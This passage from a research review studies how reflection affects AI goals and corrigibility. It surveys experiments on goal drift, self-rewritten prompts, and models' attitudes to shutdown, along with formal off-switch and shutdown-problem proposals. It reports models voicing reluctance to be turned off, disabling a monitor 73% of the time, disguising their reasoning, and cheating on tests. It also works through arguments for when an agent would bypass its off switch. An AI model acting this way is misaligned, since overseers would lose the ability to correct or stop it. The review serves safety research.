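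This is a strong reply to the idea that a model could argue itself out of following instructions. It is a weaker reply to the idea that a model could reinterpret them, as the reader partly conceded. People can tell whether they have satisfied their thirst, because only drinking relieves it. But following instructions depends on what counts as an instruction, who may give one and what it means, and a model can revise its views on all of these while its urge to comply stays just as strong.

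Another reason for hope is that good character usually survives reflection. A kind ten-year-old rarely grows into a cruel adult, and a kind person would refuse a pill that removed their concern for others. Herd replies that people also have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working whatever they conclude, and that language models lack these. That difference is real, but training might still produce something equally durable in another way.

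A model might also decide that it has no overall goal and go on doing whatever seems natural in each situation. Herd finds this possible but precarious. Sooner or later someone will ask the model to pursue a goal as well as it can, and it may realise that this means making the goal permanent.

How much this matters depends on whether the model remembers its conclusions between tasks. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a model reasons its way to a new top goal during any one task. If it forgets everything between tasks, the new goal will affect about one task in a thousand. If it stores the conclusion and reads it at the start of every later task, there is a 63% chance that its goal will have permanently changed within a thousand tasks.

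## What happens when language models think longer about values and goals?

The 0.1% chance in that example is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often reasoning leads a model to a new goal. Since Lucassen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, researchers have mostly studied easier, related questions: how longer reasoning changes a model's descriptions of itself, whether its advice fits its stated values, and whether it keeps to an assigned goal during long tasks.

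### More reasoning about being turned off

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users can make that chain longer or shorter. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models do worse. It tested nine models, all from the first half of 2025. The researchers varied the length of the reasoning by adding phrases such as "think harder" to the prompt and setting a limit on the number of tokens (words or parts of words). The highest limit for Claude Sonnet 4 was 16,384 tokens.

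One set of questions asks models how they feel about being turned off. In one example, a person tells the model that they have developed a better assistant and will unplug this one, and the model has to say whether it is okay with that. Sonnet 4's answers showed willingness to be turned off 60% of the time with the least reasoning and 47% with the most. The rate rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

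Gema and colleagues focused on these questions because they showed the clearest trends, so longer reasoning usually matters less than the figures suggest. Trends were flat or noisy on most of their 15 sets of safety questions. On some questions about accepting correction, several models gave less safe answers with some reasoning than with none, but further reasoning made little difference.

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question, for example by denying that it had any "sense of self-preservation". With the longest reasoning, it often described a reluctance to stop working and wondered whether the reluctance was real or simulated. In the unplugging example, it accepted that a better assistant would be the better outcome, but still answered that it was not okay with the plan because it considered this the more honest report of its inner state. That answer is weak evidence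 about whether Sonnet 4 would try to prevent a shutdown.

Longer reasoning may have uncovered a preference missing from the short answers, or it may have created one. The question asks how the model feels, so a model that keeps looking for a feeling will probably find something to report. Gema and colleagues saw a similar problem on questions with known answers. They asked how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange had, and added irrelevant probability puzzles. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%.

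When Opus 4 had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it the grades of a few other students largely corrected this. But nobody can give a model similar correct answers about whether it minds being turned off.

A model's answer about shutdown also depends on what it takes itself to be. Deleting one copy destroys the model if the model is that copy, but not if it is the whole model family. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, its running process, its preferences, its lineage or its goals. Although the statements expressed no wishes or values, each version became more likely to resist losing what it had learned to identify with,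 while its attitude to losing the other things hardly changed.

Longer reasoning might therefore change a model's answer by changing how the model describes itself, even if its goals stay the same. This change could still have practical effects. When Hao and Ho gave these models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

### Stated values and actual advice

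Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that models state with the advice they give, using 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for help with a dilemma. For each scenario, a model indicated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It also wrote the advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. Another model then judged which values the advice expressed.

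Rakshit and colleagues scored the match between ratings and advice from 0 to 1, on a scale where random labels would get about 0.3. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered directly and 0.422 when it reasoned first. On a smaller set of 500 scenarios, reasoning lowered the match for three of four models:

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
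| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the other two models from 2025. Gemini 3 Flash, the only one that improved, is also the newest, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

Reasoning made little difference to the distance between GPT-4o's ratings and its advice. Rakshit and colleagues counted one step between "encourage" and "neutral" and two between "encourage" and "discourage", so the largest possible total for ten values is 20. GPT-4o's advice was on average 3.37 steps from its ratings without reasoning and 3.57 with it.

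A poorer match may also reflect better advice, because the model gives its ratings without the four steps of reasoning. Suppose it says that its advice to an unhappy employee should encourage security, then notices while reasoning that she has two years' savings and a good offer elsewhere. Advising her to leave would match the ratings less well but might be better advice. Judging deliberation by ratings made without it counts any change of mind as a loss, like judging the lawyer's shorter hours by her old ambition.

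GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it more often kept security and concern for everyone's welfare. Rakshit and colleagues favour the explanation that training models to give socially acceptable answers may filter out self-interested values at the last step, whatever the reasoning contained.

A further experiment with GPT-4o fits this explanation. Other models compared its work with its ratings and corrected mismatches. Two rounds of rewriting the final advice raised the match score from 0.451 to 0.577, while two rounds of correcting the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. The same judging method guided the rewriting and scored the result, so the score may have risen partly because the advice was tailored to that method. However, human readers also thought the rewritten advice matched the ratings better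 in about two thirds of comparisons, excluding ties.

What a model says about its values is generally weak evidence of what it will do. Naming a value and acting on it are different tasks, and a model may be good at one but bad at the other. Most stated values are also too general to settle a hard case. If an assistant says it values both honesty and kindness, a traveller still can't predict whether it will admit that the hotel they have just booked is a poor choice. That depends on how much kindness the assistant will give up for honesty, and the best way to find out is to watch what it does when the two conflict.

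### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it could write drafts, test them in conversations, and then adopt one or declare itself finished. In some runs the model had no assigned task. In others, Stroganov asked it to make itself happier or to make itself better, and let it decide what that meant. Stroganov ran each combination of model and task three times, for a total of 54 runs, usually with a limit of 20 rounds.

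This experiment comes closest to goal deliberation among the recent ones, because the models chose both what to aim for and when to stop. Stroganov also checked whether the changes helped. For a sample of changes from the runs about becoming better, five of the models answered a test question under both the old and new prompts. Each model then picked the better of its two answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. If its choice depended on the order of the answers, Stroganov counted no clear difference.

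| Model | Runs it finished | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

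Both Claude models always reported that they were finished, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one run (11%). Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and the model was still reporting improvements at the end. In one round it mostly replaced adjectives ("Adaptive" became "Dynamic", for instance) and called the result a "remarkable evolution".

Unreliable testing alone can't explain this, because GPT-4o rejected hardly any of its drafts. If it had judged useless changes by tossing a coin, it would have rejected about half. In 531 test conversations during the runs about becoming better, it never asked two versions of the prompt the same question in the same round. An agent that uses the value of computation to decide when to stop must estimate how much another round would help, and GPT-4o had no sound basis for that estimate.

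The Claude models' early stopping looks sensible by comparison, but there is little evidence for it. Most of their gains came from the first prompt they wrote. Only six of their comparisons involved later changes, and of those, two were better, two were worse and two showed no clear difference. Across all the models tested, the first prompt a model wrote for itself beat an empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

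Whether models finished also depended on the task. They finished 15 of the 18 runs with no assigned task, but only 7 of the 18 in which they had to become better. Grok-4 finished every run without a task but none of the runs in which it had to become better, because it kept adding items such as "health literacy" to a list of things it would promote. An agent with an open-ended instruction to improve can nearly always find something to add.

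The values in the prompts were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value, and GPT-4o's prompts kept the shared values through 100 rounds. But individual words came and went. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but in the model's own tests, it performed as well with this prompt as with a 50-word version.

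These results are only weak evidence that a model's goals survive reflection. Rewriting a system prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned in training. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values outside the experiment, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The values therefore probably came from training, and the models might have written them down no matter how long they reflected. Stroganov also looked only at the values in the text of the prompts and didn't check whether the models acted on them.

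The study is small, and one unusual run can change a model's result for a given task by a third. All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Stroganov discloses that Claude, which did well in the study, helped write the paper.

### Reflection without an outside check

Self-revision may achieve little when a model has only its own text to work with. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small, older models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to improve their own answers over ten rounds. The tasks covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half of the 144 sequences included one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact.

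Without the check, each version differed less and less from the one before. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the difference fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. With a check, the difference rose 28%, from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth.

DeVilling concludes that a model can't make progress by reflecting unless it receives information from outside. That is too strong, because someone who rechecks a sum can find a mistake without learning any new facts. The models were also told not to add new information except at the check, which would limit the changes anyway. A writer who has nearly finished would also make fewer changes.

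The flat accuracy is more informative than the shrinking changes, because the amount of rewriting is a poor guide to whether reflection is working. A model can also make many changes without making progress. When GPT-4o rewrote its own prompts to try to become better, typically about 30% of the distinct words in each prompt were new, yet it couldn't reliably tell the resulting answers apart.

An assistant interpreting someone else's goal can check its interpretation with that person, but a model questioning its own final goal can at most test the beliefs behind it and ask people for objections it hasn't thought of.

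### Drift during long work

An agent can also depart from its goal without deliberating about it. Goal drift, a departure from an assigned goal during long work, is hard to catch because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts it, it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions".

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in a simulated investment firm. The researchers told a model to choose stocks that would maximise profit or, in other runs, minimise carbon emissions. The model then received emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch. The drift score was the share of the budget that the model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. If the shares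 were 80% and 60%, the score would be 0.2.

The researchers tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ended between 0.51 and 0.93 for profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for emissions. Telling the model that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

The models had more trouble returning to a goal after working on a subgoal. In another test, they had to pursue profit until the fund reached a given size or met some other condition, and then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they tended to continue. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, and failed to sell a few of its old stocks only in the hardest conditions.

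To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the subgoal phase with one repeated token, keeping the original instructions just as far back in the text. This mostly produced much less drift, so distance alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that models copy patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, an agent that spends long enough on a subgoal may start treating it as the main goal without ever comparing the two.

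*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven newer models or model versions, all from 2025. These barely drifted from the profit goal during 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the models instead took over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-step subgoal, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time.

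A model that does well on tasks it starts may therefore do badly on tasks it takes over, which matters if agents hand work to each other. Menon and colleagues also found that some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held.

Reasoning helped some models follow a new goal. In one test, Menon and colleagues waited 15 steps, then changed the instructions from maximising profit to minimising emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the version that reasoned first was much better at switching to the new goal. Reasoning didn't help Sonnet 4.5 in every test, so how much it protects against goal drift seems to depend on the model and the situation.

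An agent can also lose track of its goal because of how it manages its memory. During long tasks, many agents compress the record of their earlier work to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that compression can silently erase material and so cause drift.

Even a short conversation can change which values a model favours. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) followed three open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families through ten-turn conversations about dilemmas. They used each model's internal activity, rather than its words, to estimate which of two values it favoured. With no instructions to favour either value, Qwen3 14B moved 0.87 standard deviations towards security and away from self-direction. The largest Llama model hardly moved between concern for others and power. Instructions to favour a particular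 value often seemed to work at first, but had no effect or the opposite effect by the end of the conversation.

### Telling drift from a change of mind

An agent makes a considered change when it examines its goal and alters it for reasons. A drift score can't distinguish a considered change from drift, because it measures only what the agent does. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulation of an emergency room in which models were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and patient deaths pressured the models to put the sickest first. A model that moved a dying uninsured patient up the queue would count as drifting. It might have yielded to pressure, or it might have judged the instruction wrong, as many people would.

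Researchers could partly distinguish drift from a considered change of goal by looking at what causes the change. Buying the same kind of stock thirty times is not in itself a reason to value profit over emissions, so a change that depends on repetition is probably drift. Researchers could also remind the agent of its original goal. An agent that has drifted should often return to that goal, whereas one that has changed its mind should explain why it won't. In several of the handover tests, models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly but left the old money where it was, which looks much more like drift than a considered change.

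Asking an agent to state its goal provides only limited evidence about whether it has drifted. Arike and colleagues did this with each model at the end of one test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal and GPT-4o mini did in most runs, which matched the models' drift scores. These statements are better evidence than the values in a self-written prompt, because the researchers could compare them with what the models had just done. But a model that has drifted might infer its goal from its recent behaviour and then find reasons for it. It would then sound as though it had changed its mind, even though the behaviour came first.

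### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how long a model deliberates about whether to keep a goal and then measures whether its conduct changes. Researchers could test this by giving many copies of a current model the same goal and the same long task. Some copies would start work at once, while others would first spend a short or a long time considering whether the goal was right. Another group would spend just as long planning how to achieve the goal, to separate the effects of deliberating about it from those of producing extra text. The task would need to include choices where pursuing the original goal would require different actions from pursuing its likely replacements.

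The researchers should then test the models again in new sessions, with and without their earlier notes, to see whether any change lasts. They should also use new models, because Rakshit and colleagues, Stroganov, and Menon and colleagues all tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones often behaved quite differently from the older ones.

The results would be easiest to interpret for assigned goals, because the person who set the goal could say whether the model understood it better after reflecting. Goals that a model acquired in training would be harder to study, because researchers could see that the model's behavior had changed but might not be able to tell whether it had abandoned its old goal or come to understand it better.

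## Does reflection on goals make an agent easier or harder to correct?

Being able to correct a model matters a great deal when researchers can't tell whether it has abandoned its goal or come to understand it better. Reflection can make an agent easier or harder to correct. An agent has more reason to accept correction if it discovers that its own judgment is unreliable, but less if it becomes sure it knows what its principal wants. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that keep an agent corrigible however sure it becomes.

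### Why an agent with a fixed goal resists

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for a corrigible agent. It should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them. It shouldn't deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, the agent should repair it or at least report the fault. It should also preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

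An agent with a fixed final goal has reasons to resist correction, as Omohundro argued. Telling the agent that its goal is mistaken doesn't remove those reasons. For example, an assistant whose final goal is a low fare may fully understand that its programmers meant it to find convenient flights, but it still has a reason to hide its preference from them.

The programmers could penalise deception, but the assistant would then have a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty didn't cover. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that searches for such loopholes, even if the programmers expect the search to fail.

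"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which the agent has a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. If the agent values its normal work at 10 and shutting down at 2, it will try to keep people away from the button. If it values shutting down at 15, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. The programmers could instead keep adjusting the reward for shutdown to match what the agent would expect to gain if nobody pressed the button.

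This makes the agent indifferent to the button, but it has strange effects. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's work is worth 10 or nothing. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the work is worth 10, so the agent would also receive 10 for shutting down after tails. Building the arm would double the value it expects. The agent also wouldn't accept any inconvenience to make sure that machines it built obeyed the button.

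Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements. They wrote that an ideal agent "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but nobody knew how to express this formally.

### Deferring to someone who knows better

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an agent a reason to accept correction. The agent is a robot whose goal is to satisfy its principal's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can bypass its off switch and act immediately; propose the action and wait for the principal to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

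Suppose an act is worth 10 to the principal with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the robot waits, the principal makes the right decision 90% of the time. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−10) = 5,

so the robot should wait.

Now suppose the robot thinks about the principal's past requests and becomes 95% sure that the act is good. Acting is now worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so the robot has a reason to bypass the switch. In general, if p is the probability that the act is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 1. The robot stops deferring when p rises above 0.9, because its own chance of being wrong is then smaller than the principal's.

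If the principal never made mistakes, waiting would be worth 10p, which is at least as much as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational principal, and that it gains if the act might be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the principal's decision serving as free information. But the gain shrinks as the robot grows more certain, and once the robot is completely certain, any chance that the principal will make a mistake makes acting better.

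An agent can be right to stop deferring to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that a robot with a correct model of a person can do at least as well for them by working out what they want as by obeying every order, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As the robot learns what the person wants, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for them.

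Reflection can therefore benefit the principal even when it reduces deference. Suppose the robot starts out 60% confident that its action is right, and thinking is equally likely to raise this to 95% or lower it to 25%. At 95% it acts, for an expected payoff of 9, and at 25% it waits, for an expected payoff of 1.5. The average is 5.25, compared with 5 for a robot that always waits.

The robot should be more certain before it acts when a mistake would do more harm. If a bad act were worth −100 instead of −10, acting at 95% certainty would be worth 4.5 and waiting would be worth 8.05. The robot should then keep deferring until it is about 99% sure.

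### When the agent's confidence is misplaced

These calculations use the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the robot is 95% sure but the true chance is still 60%, acting is worth 2 instead of 9, and the principal loses 3 compared with waiting. If the robot's confidence is justified, acting gains only 0.5 over waiting. A designer who thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that the robot is overconfident in this way should prefer a robot that always waits. A robot that is too unsure of itself will be easy to correct but not very useful.

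More deliberation won't correct an agent's overconfidence if the agent has left out something that matters. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that learned a person's preferences from orders. When a robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. For example, a cleaning robot that knows about speed and neatness, but not about the sleeping baby, will treat an order to leave the hall alone as a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than robots that obeyed blindly.

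Milli and colleagues suggested a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether its model can explain each one taken alone. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, the test, with a trial period of ten orders, improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that an agent protected against some errors will still resist correction of the others. In Carey's main example, a system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error makes an outcome worth −50 to the person look like the best one available. No other case can yield more than 2, so the average result can't exceed

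0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−50) = −0.6,

whatever the person orders. Giving the system an off switch that it is free to ignore doesn't help. The faulty system could know everything about the person and still go ahead, because the fault lies in how it turns that knowledge into values.

A system whose code forces it to stop on command does better, with an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation where it would receive the command, the average becomes negative again. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes from results like these that if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulators should rely more on permissions and other outside limits that don't need its cooperation.

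Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call a closely related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that is supposed to satisfy human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to pay attention to people only until it learns the colour. If people rush to switch it off, it may infer that it chose the wrong colour, but it can't infer that they don't want paperclips, because it gave that possibility a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

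The AI may resist correction even before it finishes learning. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn only from the principal's decision. If it could instead disable the switch and investigate for itself, with only a 5% chance of reaching the wrong answer, doing so would be worth 5.5 at the start, more than the 5 it gets by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information could give a robot this kind of reason to disable its switch.

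Defenders of goal uncertainty reply that an AI will stop deferring only when that is good for people, provided its hypotheses include the true goal and it reasons well about them. On this view, an AI that wrongly resists correction does so because its starting assumptions are wrong. This seems right, but the problem remains, because people most need an off switch when those assumptions are wrong.

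### When reflection supports oversight

An agent can also reflect on how reliable its reflection is. Suppose the robot that is 95% sure checks its record and finds that it was right only 80% of the time when it was this confident. It should lower its estimate to 80%. Acting is then worth 6 and waiting is worth 7, so the robot should go back to deferring.

It can reach a similar conclusion without a record. Suppose it accepts that there is a one in seven chance that its reasoning has misled it and the true figure is still 60%. Its overall estimate should then be

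6/7 × 0.95 + 1/7 × 0.6 = 0.9,

which is exactly where acting and waiting are equally good. If it has any more doubt than that, it should wait. A robot that cares about what its principal wants can therefore share the designer's reason for keeping the off switch.

Such an agent might even ask people to stop it. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent never to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

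Whether reflection makes an agent easier to correct depends on its final goal. An assistant that cares only about finding low fares might discover that it often misreads fare rules. That gives it a reason to accept advice about fares, but not to let anyone replace its goal. Doubting its own judgment makes an agent more open to correction only if it thinks the people correcting it know something relevant to what it cares about.

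*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a capable agent might also conclude that it should accept correction because this preserves people's trust and the legitimacy of their institutions. This is plausible for an agent that depends on people's cooperation. But if the agent values trust only as a means, its reason to accept correction will weaken as it becomes able to manage without them, which is when correction matters most.

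Nobody has shown in practice that an agent's reflection on its fallibility supports oversight, so for now the case rests mainly on argument. Claude Sonnet 4's answers showed less willingness to be turned off after longer reasoning, but this is only weak evidence against the claim. An agent in the off-switch game will stop deferring if it has good enough evidence that it is more reliable than its principal, so a designer who wants deference to last has to give the agent another reason to defer.

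### Making the agent value correction

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training a model whose one overriding goal is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. The model would then protect itself only to remain useful to the principal, and it would shut down at once if told to.

This design makes reflection part of being corrigible. Potham and Harms's training text describes an agent "cautiously reflecting on itself as a flawed tool". In one of its examples, a principal asks for pictures of cats. The agent notices that cat pictures seem unrelated to the principal's power to correct it, so a foolish agent might think obeying didn't matter. But the principal's orders are part of that power, so the agent draws the cats. Much depends on interpreting the goal well, because a model that stopped at the first thought could ignore the order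 and still believe it was corrigible.

Potham and Harms hope that corrigibility will reinforce itself. A model that mostly wants to empower its principal might see that it could do so better by becoming more corrigible, and ask for help correcting its remaining faults. If so, reflection would reduce the errors left by training. But the model would judge each correction by the goals it already had. If it cared mostly about empowering its principal and a little about finishing research reports, it might still resist a correction that would stop it from writing them. Nobody knows how close to full corrigibility a model would have to start for reflection to make it more corrigible.

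The 2025 paper proposes a programme of experiments but reports no results. According to Wilbin's notes on an interview with Harms recorded that October, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen doubts that attempting it would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early try.

The principal might also order something harmful. In one training example, an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. The text labels this behaviour as wrong for the kind of agent it describes, because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's power to correct it. Potham and Harms suggest technical limits that would block some harmful acts whatever the principal said. Such limits seem necessary, but if the model came to value them for their own sake, keeping itself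 correctable would no longer be its only goal.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps several goals but ranks them:

1. Wait for a person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that can't be reversed.
5. Do the task well.

The agent adds up its scores on all five values, with weights large enough that success at the task can't make up for violating a higher-ranked value. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game scores 50 on the first value for waiting and −50 for acting without approval. At 95% confidence, acting scores 0.5 higher on the task but 100 lower on the first value, so the robot waits, as it would even if it were completely certain.

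Nayebi proved that this design meets Soares and colleagues' shutdown requirements in a single-step version of the game in which the person and the agent each see only part of the situation. The requirement about building other agents doesn't arise in that version. If the agent learns the five values imperfectly, the upper bound on its chance of breaking a rule rises in proportion to the error.

A second theorem covers longer tasks and agents that create other agents, but it requires the margin protecting each safety value to outweigh anything the agent could gain later. Given how Nayebi defines the margins, this is possible only if the agent gives each step less than a ninth of the weight it gives the step before. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that plans far ahead.

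Tampering is a further problem. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide, for every agent someone might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules, but a procedure can check an agent's behaviour over a limited period.

In everyday use, the main drawback is that the agent asks for approval whenever it can. A travel assistant built this way might ask before every search, and a traveller who has approved two hundred harmless requests may not read the next one. This matters because corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi's proof that people benefit from the agent draws on Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) and assumes that the person always switches the agent off when the evidence suggests the act would do harm.

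Finite weights also can't create an absolute rule. *The Law of Stop* cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale can't forbid disobeying a shutdown command in every case, because the penalty would have to be infinite. Nayebi avoids part of this problem by capping the value of the task. But an agent that loses 100 by failing to wait might still accept a 0.4% chance of failing to wait to gain 0.5 on the task, because the expected loss is only 0.4.

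Nayebi's proofs also assume that the five values stay separate. An agent that reasoned like the nurse who replaced her rules with a concern for her patients' well-being might decide that all five values were ways of keeping people safe. It could then start acting without approval whenever that seemed safer.

### Removing what the agent gains by resisting

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any goal and turns it into one that accepts correction. The method has three parts:

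1. Give the agent a way to reject changes to its goal at no cost, so that it has no reason to go to any trouble to prevent them.
2. Score each act by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent rejected any change, whether or not it actually does.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting changes, and have the agent choose only by this immediate score.

Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10 and must cross a tile that orders it to shut down half the time. It can prevent the order by making a detour to press a button, which reduces the value of the trip by 1. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdown, the scores are:

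| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, rejects shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Presses the button first, rejects shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first, accepts shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Goes straight there, accepts shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the transformed goal, the robot goes straight to the target and stops if told to. It doesn't need to doubt whether reaching the target is good. The robot also has no reason to make people shut it down, because its score is the same whether or not an order comes.

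Hudson proved that the method works for any goal that doesn't include keeping that goal unchanged, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests a change. The agent will also let people interrupt it halfway through an action. An extended version of the method covers other agents that the agent creates, provided the designers can identify which actions would create agents that resist correction.

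Hudson tested in simple simulated worlds whether a robot would block unauthorised shutdown signals but accept authorised ones. Robots trained on the transformed goal usually did both, while those trained in other ways almost never did.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the prompt only instructed them to pass the tests, and they were told they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They cheated about as often as before, but the method is meant to make a model accept correction, not to improve its original goal, so this isn't a failure of the method.

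The experiment shows that models can follow a description of the transformed goal, but not that training would give them that goal or that they would keep it after reflection. A model trained on these scores might learn to pursue the target that the scores are about, instead of choosing whichever act scores highest. It would then have its original reason to avoid shutdown. Hudson also warns that an agent could disable its off switch as an unintended side effect, or do serious damage before anyone tells it to stop.

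The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that, as Hudson describes it, has preferences only between futures of the same length. Suppose the agent collects coins and could run for three hours or five. It prefers more coins to fewer when two futures are the same length, but has no preference between a three-hour future and a five-hour one.

Because Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences, adding one coin to the longer future doesn't make the agent prefer it, as it would if the agent valued the two futures equally. The agent therefore has no reason to spend coins on delaying its shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this design, unlike the off-switch game, doesn't require the agent to be unsure of its goal.

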